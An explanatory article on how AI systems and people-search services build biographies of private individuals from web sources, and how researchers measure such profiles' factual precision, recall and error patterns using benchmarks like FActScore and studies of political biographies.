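# Factual precision in automatically generated biographies of private individuals

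## How a profile of a private person is assembled from the web

An automatically generated profile is a short biography of a named person that software writes from online material, such as news reports, social media, staff pages and public registers. The subject is the person the profile is meant to describe. A private individual is a subject who has no public office or fame and appears on only a few scattered web pages. A profile consists of claims, which are the smallest statements someone can check separately, such as that the subject held a particular job at a particular employer.

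People sometimes come across such profiles without asking for one. Search engines now place an AI-written summary above the list of results. *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a 2025 New York Times report published in The Star, describes a summary about a firm, the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric. Customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google's results that the firm had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though there had been no such suit. Chatbots produce similar text when a user types in a name and asks who the person is.

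People-search sites are part of the data broker industry, made up of companies that gather and sell personal information. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists the brokers' sources as web crawls, public records, online activity, what people report about themselves, and other brokers. Searching for a name and a place on 411.com, a people-search site, can return an age, a phone number, an address and an email. Recruiters and sales teams use professional databases. Juicebox, one of four platforms that *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) compares, offers more than 800 million profiles from over 60 sources. Other professional sources include staff directories and scholar records that software keeps up to date.

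### Language models, retrieval and agents

In the newer settings, the text is written by a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to predict which words come next. It retains some facts from that training, but rare ones poorly. In a survey of the research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact shapes the model in proportion to how often it appears in the training text, so common patterns tend to overwrite uncommon facts. Asked about an obscure person, a model often produces a fluent, plausible falsehood when it should express uncertainty.

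*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of privacy risk, tested how accurately chatbots could describe people from memory. It gave five chatbots the names and affiliations of 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a computer science conference. Without web search, three of the chatbots refused most requests. Four of the five got no facts right, and the fifth got about 7% right.

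Developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches pages that match the question and the model writes its answer from them. An agent is a language model that searches in a loop, using the results of each search to choose the next. The loop matters for biographies because nobody can tell in advance which pages will be relevant. For example, a job title on one page may be the search term needed to find another.

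Web access alone does not make a profile accurate. When Chen and colleagues turned on search, the share of correct facts ranged from 3% for DeepSeek V3 to 71% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o reached 92% when it could also reason at length before answering. All of these models, which are now old, could search the same web, and their accuracy differed because of how they used it.

### From a name to a published profile

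Anna Berg is a fictional physiotherapist who left Northside Clinic in 2023. Another person with the same name has a fraud conviction. A news report names the physiotherapist as a witness to a bus accident. A system drafts a profile of her with ten claims, and seven are correct. The other three wrongly state that she still works at Northside, that she was convicted of fraud, and that she caused the accident, though each is based on a real page.

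A profile starts from a name and details that distinguish the subject from namesakes, such as a birth year, town or employer. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes up the careers of politicians and officials. It starts each search from the full name, birth year, nationality and known offices, and adds documented aliases and transliterations. Chen and colleagues' agent started with only a name and a main affiliation. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles the public work of experts, first runs one web search and one model call to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the run stops if no user is present.

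With too few details, the system cannot reliably identify the person, but an outdated detail may be worse. Suppose someone requests a profile of "Anna Berg, Northside Clinic" after Berg has left the clinic. The request contains a stale claim, one that was once true and is now taken as current. Chen and colleagues' design repeats the starting facts in every later query. That keeps the search from drifting, but it would also keep biasing Berg's profile towards Northside.

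*mimeo* runs eight searches in parallel, one for each kind of material (interviews, podcasts, books, papers and so on). If it finds more than 25 sources, a model scores how central each is to the person's public record and keeps the best. This suits experts, but for someone with no podcasts, such as a physiotherapist, an agent that follows up scraps of information is a better fit. In Zhu and colleagues' system, one component keeps a running summary and a list of missing information. It passes the missing items one at a time to a second component, which searches, opens pages and stores useful excerpts with their sources.

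In one worked example, an agent profiled Jean-Paul Senninger, a Luxembourg diplomat with no Wikipedia article of his own. The agent made seven searches, got 95 results, opened 17 pages and kept 12. The first round of searches, in English and French, outlined his career. The second, in French, looked for his political party, schooling and family. In about 25 minutes, the agent recovered 19 of the 24 claims in the reference record, nine of them fully and ten in part. The best of three human researchers also recovered 19, but took more than seven hours.

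The typical error at this stage is omission. The run on Senninger omitted two posts he held in a party youth wing, in 1978 and 1982. But a search can also introduce false claims. An agent bases each new query on what it has already found, so a single page about the wrong Anna Berg can lead it to collect more about her.

The software must then decide which search results are about the subject. In Chen and colleagues' agent, a model first scores the snippet under each result for relevance to the known facts, novelty and likely value. If the total passes a threshold, the agent opens the page, summarizes it, and checks more carefully that it is about the right person.

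Because the marks are added together, high novelty can make up for weak relevance. A namesake's fraud conviction, for example, would be highly novel in a profile of a physiotherapist. If the second check misses the mistake, the result is conflation, the joining of facts about two people into one profile. Zhu and colleagues report that their agent distinguished a Greek diplomat from a physicist of the same name by his middle initial, birthplace, legal education and career dates, but a short court report may give only a name and an age.

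**Extracting claims.** Next, a model turns the chosen pages into separate claims. Zhu and colleagues store each claim as a line with start and end dates, an organisation and a role. A sentence taken from an article has to make sense on its own, so *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) uses a model to expand partial names and abbreviations and resolve ambiguous references, including references to time, wherever the context allows.

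Every such substitution is a judgment that can go wrong. "Joined us last year" can't be converted to a year without the date of the page, and many staff pages are undated. If Northside never took down its old page, the profile will list Berg's job there with no end date, and readers will take it as current. Extraction can also lose a person's role in an event. A record that keeps "Berg" and "bus accident" but drops "witness" is already seriously misleading. In the Senninger run, the agent entered "Loyalist" as a formal party position, which no source supported.

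The amount of text also matters. Zhu and colleagues compared claims drawn from full documents, typically about 300,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person, with claims drawn from selected excerpts of about 30,000 tokens. The excerpts gave better results, although they came from the same pages. In a long input, relevant facts get lost and contradictions accumulate.

A model then turns the claims into prose. Simpler systems write directly from the fetched pages, so there is no list of claims to inspect. In both cases, the model may add information that the material lacks. Zhu and colleagues warn that models can make up information to reconcile conflicting signals in a very long input. Berg's accident is a simpler example. If the material links Berg's name to a collision without giving a role, the model will tend to supply one, and a sentence saying that Berg caused the collision reads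 as naturally as one saying that Berg saw it.

Some sites have an editor read the draft before publishing it, but an AI search summary reaches the reader without one. Publication can also add errors. The Star reports that a news site based in India used a chatbot to write an article about an Irish broadcaster facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct, and put a photograph of the radio presenter Dave Fanning, who faced no such charge, beside it. Microsoft's MSN portal then carried the article to readers in Ireland.

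When several websites copy an error, it looks better supported than it is. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), a study of data brokers in California, identifies several groups of people-search companies that run nearly identical websites. One group consists of Intelius, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate. The same claim on all three sites may come from a single record. Once a profile is published on the web, another system's search can also pick it up.

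### Why private individuals are harder to describe

The difficulty stems from how few pages mention a private person. Zhu and colleagues' agents kept roughly 18 to 25 sources per person for the officials in their American and OECD samples. One wrong page among twenty will probably contradict the others, so a careful system may detect the error. If only four pages appear to be about Berg and one is about the fraudster, the other three may contain nothing that contradicts it.

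A private individual has no encyclopedia article to check a profile against, whereas Zhu and colleagues could compare their output with Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. The best reference is usually the subject's own knowledge, which also makes the accuracy of profiles harder to measure.

Searches for a private person's name turn up better-known people who share it, and even two obscure people are easy to mix up. He et al. studied services that find and remove people's records from data brokers, and asked 25 customers to check what the services had found under their details. The customers recognised 41% of the records as their own. Another 31% concerned someone else, and for the remaining 28% they could not tell or could not open the page. The sample is small, and some of the errors may come from the services' matching rather than the brokers' records. Still, these mismatches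 occurred even though all the services ask for at least an email address and a city as well as a name.

Chen and colleagues got a much better result with ordinary people. Thirty volunteers of varied ages and occupations let the agent profile them, then checked every item themselves. They confirmed 92% of the facts, which came from an average of fewer than nine web pages per person. A profile can therefore be good even when there is little material about someone online. However, about one fact in thirteen was still wrong, and the overall accuracy figure gives a wrong hobby the same weight as a wrong criminal conviction.

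Private individuals also have little means of responding to a profile, and may never learn that it exists. Those who do find an error may be unable to get it fixed. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, which agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle it. The FTC alleged that the companies had told customers a person had a criminal or arrest record when the record was only a traffic ticket. According to the complaint, the "Remove" button hid an item only from the customer who pressed it, and the companies never investigated items that customers flagged as inaccurate.

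Under US defamation law, a "private figure" has to prove only negligence, a lower bar than the reckless disregard for the truth that a public figure must show. But a private figure has to sue to benefit from that lower bar. Wolf River Electric, the largest solar contractor in its state, had a general counsel and documented losses, and it sued after Google's correction tools failed to help. About a year after its sales staff first noticed cancellations, a Google search for the firm's name and "complaint" still produced a false statement about a suit by the attorney general.

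## What factual precision means and how it is measured

Factual precision is the share of a profile's claims that are correct about the subject:

factual precision = correct claims ÷ all claims in the profile

Factual precision is the share of a profile's claims that are correct. Seven of the ten claims in Anna Berg's draft profile are correct, so its factual precision is 70%. Precision does not measure recall, the share of the known relevant facts about the subject that the profile includes, so a profile with one correct job title and nothing else scores 100%.

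Before dividing the number of correct claims by the total, someone has to decide which claims are correct, and for a private individual there is rarely a text that settles this. Most published figures are therefore based on whether a source supports each claim, which is easier to observe.

### Supported, true, and true of the subject

A claim is supported if a cited or retrieved source confirms it. Newspapers and registers contain mistakes, so a supported claim can still be false. If Berg once won a swimming prize and nobody wrote about it online, no search will confirm the claim, even though it is true.

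A claim can also be true of one person and false of another. "Anna Berg has a fraud conviction" would be accurate in a court report about one Anna Berg but false in a profile of a physiotherapist with the same name. A checker must therefore decide both whether the source supports the claim and whether the source is about the person being profiled.

| Claim in the profile | What a page bearing her name offers | The facts | Correct about the subject? |
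|---|---|---|---|
| Works at Northside Clinic | Support, from an old staff page | She left in 2023 | No |
| Has a fraud conviction | Support, from a court report | The conviction is a namesake's | No |
| Caused a bus accident | No support: the news report names her as a witness | She only saw it | No |
| Seven other claims | Support | True of her | Yes |

Suppose a checker searches the web for each claim and accepts any page that bears Berg's name. It rejects only the accident claim, one of ten, and reports a precision of 90%, when the real figure is 70%. A checker that also compared ages or occupations might reject the conviction claim and report 80%, but it would still accept the outdated claim about Northside unless it checked the page's date.

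These two errors are typical of systems that write from the web. Such a system takes many of its false claims from real pages, and a checker that runs similar searches will find the same pages. A model that writes from memory tends instead to invent details that appear nowhere, so a search exposes them.

### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work builds on, which is to judge each claim in a text separately. Evaluators had often judged whole sentences, which works badly for biographies because one sentence can mix true and false details, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did.

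The team chose 183 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. All had Wikipedia pages, and they covered five levels of rarity and four regions of the world. The team gave three systems the request "Tell me a bio of", followed by each person's name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT generated the biographies without a search engine, while Perplexity combined a language model with one. The team excluded the cases in which a system declined to answer.

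InstructGPT then split each sentence into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the result. A sentence listing television programmes in which Ylona Garcia had appeared became eight statements, including that she had appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show.

Other annotators, who had fact-checking experience, then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. They labelled four of the claims about Garcia as supported. They labelled two as not supported because Wikipedia did not confirm that she had appeared in two of the programmes. They labelled the last two claims, that those programmes were TV shows, as irrelevant.

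A biography's score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, including irrelevant ones, so the sentence about Garcia would score 50%. A system's score is the mean of its biographies' scores, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. If a system makes two errors in a biography of four claims and two in another of 40, its score is 72.5%, although 91% of its claims are right.

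InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia pages, but it misstated some of their contents. One biography called a baseball player a league's Pitcher of the Year, when the league had named the player Pitcher of the Week. Perplexity's citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36% of its supported sentences had one, compared with 38% of its unsupported sentences.

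Min and colleagues found that precision fell steeply for less prominent people, measuring prominence by mentions in Wikipedia and visits to the person's page. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the least prominent. Perplexity's score fell by half, even though it could search. Everyone in the sample, including the least prominent people, had a Wikipedia article.

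OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of wrong claims in answers to FActScore's prompts. In its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the share was 24.2% for the older model o3 and 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, where the models had web access, the shares were 5.7% and 1.0%, respectively. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are out of date. The prompts are also about people with Wikipedia pages, so even a 1% error rate is little evidence of how accurate a model is about private individuals.

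FActScore deliberately checks whether a chosen source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues list three assumptions: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia articles about known people nearly meet the first and third assumptions. The web pages about Berg do not, since an old page places her at Northside and a newer one may place her elsewhere.

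The method also establishes in advance who the subject is. The annotators worked from the right person's article, so they could catch claims about someone else. When a request for a biography of John Estes produced the career of William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*, they marked the claims irrelevant even though they were accurate. Without the article, a checker might find ample support for these claims under a very similar name. About a quarter of Perplexity's biographies contained sentences that were themselves irrelevant to the subject, against about 1% for the other two systems. Researchers later built a variant, D-FActScore, for texts that merge several people.

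Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built software to do it. For each claim, the software retrieves passages from the subject's Wikipedia page, and a language model labels the claim as supported or unsupported by them. The team reports an error below 2%, but that figure compares average scores, not labels on individual claims. If the software wrongly labels ten claims in a hundred as supported and ten others as unsupported, the errors cancel out in the average even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

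In tests, one version of the checker estimated Perplexity's average precision to within 0.1 percentage points, but its F1 score on single claims was only 51 out of 100. F1 is high only when a checker finds most of the unsupported claims and raises few false alarms. A version that used ChatGPT as the judge scored 66 on single claims but estimated the average less accurately.

Errors that cancel out do little harm when the aim is to rank systems, but they matter a great deal when someone uses the same checker to decide whether Berg's profile may keep the sentence about fraud. For example, several versions of the checker accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

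### Claim checkers since 2023

According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the usual method is still to split a text into claims, search for evidence and judge each claim. The main change has been in the source of the evidence. SAFE, one of several checkers that *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, searches the web for each claim and judges it from the results. VeriScore also searches the web, but first leaves out unverifiable statements, such as opinions.

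Automatic checkers agree with people more often when they use evidence from the web. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three annotators with full internet access label 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched the annotators' majority label on 70% of the claims. Its disagreements arose mainly because one Wikipedia page leaves out so much. SAFE matched the majority label on 84%, and the team's own checker, BAFE, on 89%. BAFE looks at Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims it finds no support for there.

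Searching for every claim is slow, and SAFE took 28 minutes per text in that test. VeriFastScore therefore uses a small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. *EAVer* (2026) uses an agent that groups claims and reuses evidence. Grouping might help with namesakes, because a checker that considers Berg's occupation and her supposed conviction together is more likely to detect that they do not fit. But if the reused page is about the wrong person, the checker can accept several false claims at once.

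The choice of evidence can greatly affect measured precision. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same biographies, written by versions of a small model, first against web search results and then against the subjects' Wikipedia articles. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points, a larger change than any training method in the study produced. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

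They also had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its rejections are less reliable because it gives a claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. The 97% figure is especially reassuring because the annotators followed a strict rule on names, under which evidence about a different person with the same name neither supports nor contradicts a claim. But the biographies were of people well known enough to have encyclopedia articles, and pages about them are likely to come up first in a search for their names, whereas a search for Berg's name might bring up the fraudster's pages first.

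A claim can be correctly judged as supported and still be about the wrong person. A model in the same study, asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. The text scored 0.67 out of 1 for factuality because most of its claims about Kiri were right. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that did not answer the request, precision on biographies fell by 4 to 7 points. Their filter also removed some relevant claims, so the true effect may be smaller.

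How a checker splits a text into claims and restores their context also affects the measured precision. For example, restoring the context of "She worked there until 2023" gives "Anna Berg, a physiotherapist, worked at Northside Clinic until 2023." The new sentence contains several claims, and it is no longer clear which one the checker should judge.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) proposes giving the checker both a short claim to judge and a longer version of it as context. The researchers tried several combinations on biographies by 12 language models, which Min and colleagues had released. The average score was 33.0% when the checker received only the short claims, and 61.5% when a model restored the context before splitting the text and the checker received both versions. The biographies were the same throughout, so a score means little unless researchers also report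 how they split the text.

Some of the gain comes from making clear which person a claim is about. The claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family failed on its own, because the name also fits two medieval princes and a prince of Saxony, but it passed with context. The added context can also be wrong. In another case, a model added a different wrestler's legal name to a claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. A checker that judged the whole expanded sentence rejected it, while DnDScore judged only the original claim and correctly accepted it.

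Context would also help with Berg's profile. Adding to the conviction claim that Berg is a physiotherapist would give a checker a reason to reject a court report about, say, an accountant, but not a report that gives only a name and an age. Wanner and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia page in all their tests and expect more confusion when software has to find the source itself.

Restoring context before splitting also produces repeated claims. If every sentence gains the phrase "the American filmmaker Quentin Tarantino", the claim that he is an American filmmaker is counted repeatedly. Adding five copies of a true claim to Berg's profile would raise its precision from 70% to 80% without removing any errors.

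### What an average conceals

A reader sees only one profile, so the chance that a single profile is free of errors matters as well as the average precision over thousands. If each claim has the same chance p of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that a profile with n claims contains no errors is pⁿ. For 20 claims, this is about 36% at 95% precision and 82% at 99% precision.

| Precision | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
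|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

The table shows the share of profiles with no errors. Precision would have to reach about 99.7% for 95% of 20-claim profiles to be error-free.

Real errors are not independent, however. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) gives both figures for the same texts, which cover 5,891 people, places, products and other topics that five leading models of the time had all written about. GPT-4o's average precision was 95.1%, and 39.7% of its texts contained no unsupported claim. Its texts had about 27 claims each, so if errors were independent, only about 26% of them would have had no unsupported claim. Differences in length may explain part of the gap, but most likely the errors were concentrated in some of the texts.

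*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found the same pattern in a small test of questions about a set of documents. Of 40 answers, 28 contained no invented material. Gemini's four faulty answers averaged four inventions each.

Errors cluster partly because some people are much harder to describe accurately than others, as FActScore's results for rare people show. They also cluster because claims share sources. If a system mistakes a court report about Berg's namesake for one about her, the offence, court and sentence it adds to her profile will all be wrong.

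It is less clear how often one false statement leads a model to write the next. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 faulty answers, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and had the model rewrite the rest. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact lowered the share about as much, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being true.

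Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that an early error in a biography caused hardly any later ones. When they put an error into the first sentence of biographies by GPT-4o, the rest of the text was as accurate as before, at about 91%. Precision did fall from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, but they attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it could state reliably. Their example of an inserted error was a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, which doesn't change who the text is about. Mistaking one person for another is a different kind of error, and the experiment does not rule out that it leads to more errors later in the text.

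If 100 profiles contain 20 claims each, a precision of 95% means that 100 claims are false. If the errors are independent, about 64 of the profiles contain at least one, usually one or two. If instead the system confuses ten subjects with namesakes and writes ten false claims about each, 90 profiles have no false claims and the other ten are half wrong. The average precision is 95% in both cases. When errors are bunched in this way, a formula that assumes independence tends to understate both how many profiles are error-free and how bad the others are.

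It is better to count faulty profiles directly, because the share of wrong claims can miss much of an improvement. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from 2025, gives both the share of wrong claims and the share of responses with at least one major wrong claim. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the share of wrong claims fell by about a quarter, from 12.9% to 9.6%, while the share of responses with a major wrong claim fell by almost half, from 20.6% to 11.6%.

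An average also gives every claim the same weight, regardless of its importance. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a model falsify the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions. One altered answer described Geronimo as a leader of the Sioux, although he was Apache. FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7%, because each answer contained 20 to 30 claims and most were still right.

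They propose having a model label the claims that are vital to the question. An evaluator can then compute precision for those claims alone, or fail the whole text if any of them lacks support. This works better for questions with a definite answer than for profiles, where a claim may matter little to the question but a great deal to the subject. A conviction is a side issue in an answer about where Berg practises, but it is the claim most likely to lose her a job. An evaluator of profiles would need to weight claims by the harm they do if false, and to set the weights before seeing the results.

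### Measuring precision without a reference text

FActScore needs an article about each subject, and private individuals have none. The nearest substitute is a collection of web pages. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues took their topics from real conversations with chatbots, and 52% of the topics had no Wikipedia page among their sources. For each topic, they ran a Google search, kept the usable pages from the top ten results (six on average), and checked what language models wrote about the topic against those pages.

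This shows that evaluation without Wikipedia is possible, and the models did worse on topics that lacked an article. But to make the evaluation reliable, the team used GPT-4o to remove ambiguous names and dropped topics with no usable pages left. Both steps are sensible in a general test, but in a test on private individuals they would remove many of the people whose profiles are most likely to be wrong, such as the two Anna Bergs.

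Web pages also contradict one another. The team examined 119 claims that its checker had marked as unsupported in texts by two models with web access, and traced about 18% of them to conflicting pages. One page listed Dongmei Zhang of Microsoft Research Asia as Assistant Managing Director, and another as Deputy Managing Director. A checker can detect the difference but cannot tell from the wording alone which title is current.

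An evaluator can instead compare the profile with a reference record built by hand, not with search results. Volunteers supply their employment history and supporting documents, such as contracts, diplomas or entries in professional registers. Building the record takes time and requires consent, so such tests will be small. Volunteers may also differ from the people whom strangers look up, for example by having less to hide.

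The subject's own answer is often the best evidence. Berg knows whether she still works at Northside, and she knows that she is not the woman in the court report. A stranger may not be able to find out either from the web. In FActScore, even fact-checkers using Wikipedia sometimes disagreed because two people had similar names, Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. Subjects rarely mistake someone else for themselves, so the volunteers who checked their own profiles for Chen and colleagues provided evidence that no web-based checker can replace.

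But memory is unreliable on details such as the month in which a job began. Some claims concern things the subject never knew, such as the content of a complaint that nobody passed on. People also have reasons to deny embarrassing claims that are true or accept flattering ones that are false. If the fraudster were the subject, her denial would not make the conviction untrue. Berg's word alone also cannot settle who caused the accident, because she may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer. For such disputed claims, an evaluator needs a court record, a police report or another account independent of the subject.

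A subject who reads a finished profile may accept a wrong date that looks about right. Such errors are easier to catch if evaluators ask the subject for the facts before showing them the profile. It also helps to record why a claim is wrong, because listing a former job as current requires a different correction from attributing someone else's conviction to the subject.

Some claims can't be confirmed or rejected, and a precision score should show how many. If Berg confirms seven of ten claims, rejects two and cannot judge one, precision is between 70% and 80%. The range was wider in He and colleagues' study of data brokers. Customers could not tell whether 28% of the records were about them, so the share about the right person was between 41% and 69%. Leaving out those records would give a single figure of 57%, but this assumes that they resemble the rest, and records that people cannot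 identify may well be wrong more often.

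## Precision against completeness in current systems

### Recall and F1

A profile can reach high factual precision by including very little, so researchers usually report recall as well:

recall = correct claims in the profile ÷ relevant facts in the reference record

F1, the score that also rates claim checkers, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

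If precision and recall differ, F1 falls between them, closer to the lower one. Suppose a complete record of Anna Berg would hold 12 facts. Seven of the ten claims in her draft profile are correct, so its precision is 70%, its recall is 58% and its F1 is 64%. A profile containing only a correct job title has an F1 of 15%.

Suppose the system reads more pages and adds four claims about Berg, two of them correct. Recall rises to 75% and precision falls to 64%. F1 rises to 69%, even though the profile now contains five false claims instead of three, because F1 weights a missing fact and a false claim equally. That may suit a historian compiling a data set, but Berg would much rather have her profile omit a swimming prize than falsely report a conviction.

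Adding claims never lowers recall, but it lowers precision when the new claims are less accurate than the old ones, as they usually are. Search engines list the best matches first, and the main facts about a person tend to appear on several of those pages. Later searches reach outdated pages, pages about namesakes, and pages that mention the person only in passing. Reading more pages can also remove errors if the system uses them to check the claims it already has. For example, a recent staff list would show that Berg had left Northside.

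Chen and colleagues compared their agent with three doctoral students in computer science, who profiled the same 30 researchers by hand. The students found about 15 facts per person, all of them correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 in roughly the same time, and 93% were correct, which leaves about seven false facts per profile. With GPT-4.1, it found about 101, but only 79% were correct.

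Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of everything the profile should contain. For texts where nobody can draw up such a list, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) divides the number of correct claims by a number K that the evaluator picks, and caps the result at 100%. If K is 20, Berg's seven correct claims give a recall of 35%, whether they cover her career or her hobbies. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead takes its reference facts from documents that a search returns for the question, so its measure of recall depends on how good that search was.

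### Biographies of politicians

Zhu and colleagues' study of politicians is the most detailed test of biographies generated from web sources. Political scientists need records of who held which office and when, and compiling them by hand is slow. One data set on cabinet ministers in 141 countries took more than 30 research assistants over five years.

The system has two stages: synthesis, in which the agent gathers evidence, and coding, in which a model without web access turns that evidence into records. Because the stages are separate, the researchers could vary one and hold the other fixed.

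The first experiment tested coding alone, on 197 Chinese officials. Trained research assistants had recorded these officials' careers, mainly from Baidu Baike articles. Four language models received the same articles and coding rules. The best, Grok-4.1-Fast, scored 7.7 percentage points higher on F1 than the assistants. It and Gemini-2.5-Flash found 9 to 10 percentage points more of the career events, perhaps because people tire and skim when a career is long. The two Qwen models did about as well as the assistants overall, though one had lower precision. Coding one official cost about $0.13 with the best model and an estimated $6.25 by hand. When a good article already exists, extracting the facts from it is no longer the main difficulty.

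The second experiment tested the search on 398 politicians, made up of 198 Americans (cabinet members, state governors and members of Congress) and 200 ministers from 36 OECD countries. The coding models worked either from a politician's Wikipedia article or from what the agent had gathered on the web, which could include Wikipedia. Web search raised recall by 17.4 points, lowered precision by 5.1 and raised F1 by 9.4. The agent's precision was about 0.90. Even when the researchers blocked all wiki pages, recall was 13.8 points higher than with the Wikipedia article.

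These averages allow a rough estimate of how accurate the extra claims were. Precision with Wikipedia must have been about 0.955. The F1 scores imply a recall of roughly 64% with Wikipedia (F1 about 0.77) and 81% with the agent (F1 about 0.86). For every 100 facts in the reference record, the Wikipedia version would contain 64 true claims and three false ones, and the agent's version 81 true claims and eight or nine false ones. The wider search added about 17 true claims and five or six false ones, so about a quarter of the added claims were wrong, although the agent's profile as a whole was about 90% right.

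The exchange was not the same everywhere:

| Comparison | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent against Wikipedia, US and OECD | +17.4 | −5.1 | +9.4 |
| Agent against Baidu Baike, China | +3.8 | +4.7 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini agent against Grok agent | +6.2 | −4.1 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 agent against Grok agent | +12.6 | −7.9 | +5.6 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. In China, precision rose along with recall. The Chinese state manages and standardises its officials' biographies, so further pages probably confirm the first one more often than they add doubtful material. Results also varied by model. Compared with the same model reading Wikipedia, Grok's agent gained 23.5 points of recall and lost 6.8 of precision, while the other three models' agents kept about the same precision or slightly improved it. GPT-5.5 found the most, at about forty times Grok's cost, and had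 the largest loss of precision. Newer models are now available.

Results also varied by type of fact. Working from Wikipedia, Grok and Gemini averaged an F1 of 88.6% on basic details such as birth date and education, but only 56.5% on relatives. Their agents improved the score for relatives by 7 to 21 points, but it remained well below the score for basic details.

The third experiment compared selected excerpts with full documents. The excerpts raised F1 by 8.5 points and recall by 12.9 over the Wikipedia baseline, with little change in precision. The full documents raised F1 by only 3.7 points and lowered precision more. All four coding models did better with the excerpts.

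In the third experiment, the excerpts brought much of the second experiment's gain in recall without its loss of precision. The coding models in the second experiment had also received the agent's written report, which the third experiment left out. The report may have introduced some of the errors, but the two experiments used different sets of coding models, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

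### How reliable the reference record is

All these figures depend on a reference record that the researchers assembled from the output of the systems they were comparing. For each US or OECD politician, they pooled ten biographies, six from agents and four from Wikipedia articles. They split these into claims and merged those that stated the same fact in different words. GPT-5-mini then scored each claim from 1 to 5 on how well it was supported by all the evidence the agents had saved about that politician. Claims that scored 4 or 5 entered the record. For the Chinese officials, the researchers pooled the assistants' records with the models' and used mainly the Baidu article as evidence.

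Pooling is fairer than treating Wikipedia as complete, since an agent gets credit for true facts that Wikipedia lacks. But a fact that all ten biographies missed is also missing from the pooled record, so measured recall is too high. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) note the same limit in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, where a scholar's web page that every search missed could not count against any of them. The agent's recall of roughly 81% is a share of the facts these systems found between them, and the total number of facts available to find is unknown.

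By contrast, a system whose output was not in the pool loses precision when it alone finds a true fact, because the record does not contain that fact and the claim counts as false. The GPT-5.5 agent was not in the pool, so some of its 7.9-point loss of precision may come from true claims missing from the record. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect in document search. For each of six families of search models, it treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This reversed the order of ten pairs of systems on one data set and none on another, because the families there had found much the same documents. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined the comparison removed all the ranking errors.

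A false claim can also enter the record if a page supports it. A biography then gains precision by repeating the claim and loses recall by omitting it. The researchers tell the system to reject facts about namesakes, and they count any it includes as errors, but the checker has to recognise those facts from the same saved pages.

Using a model as the checker also risks circular results. *Judging the Judges* (2025) warns of this when the same model produces and grades an output, and mentions a search run that scored consistently higher under automatic judging than under human judging. GPT-5-mini wrote none of the pooled biographies, which avoids the most direct form of this problem, but it may still make the same mistakes as the models that wrote them, such as accepting a claim because it sounds typical of a politician.

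The scoring is also lenient about detail. The agent's biography of the diplomat Jean-Paul Senninger received a precision of 1.00, although more than half of its matches with the reference record were only partial, including the unsupported "Loyalist" entry.

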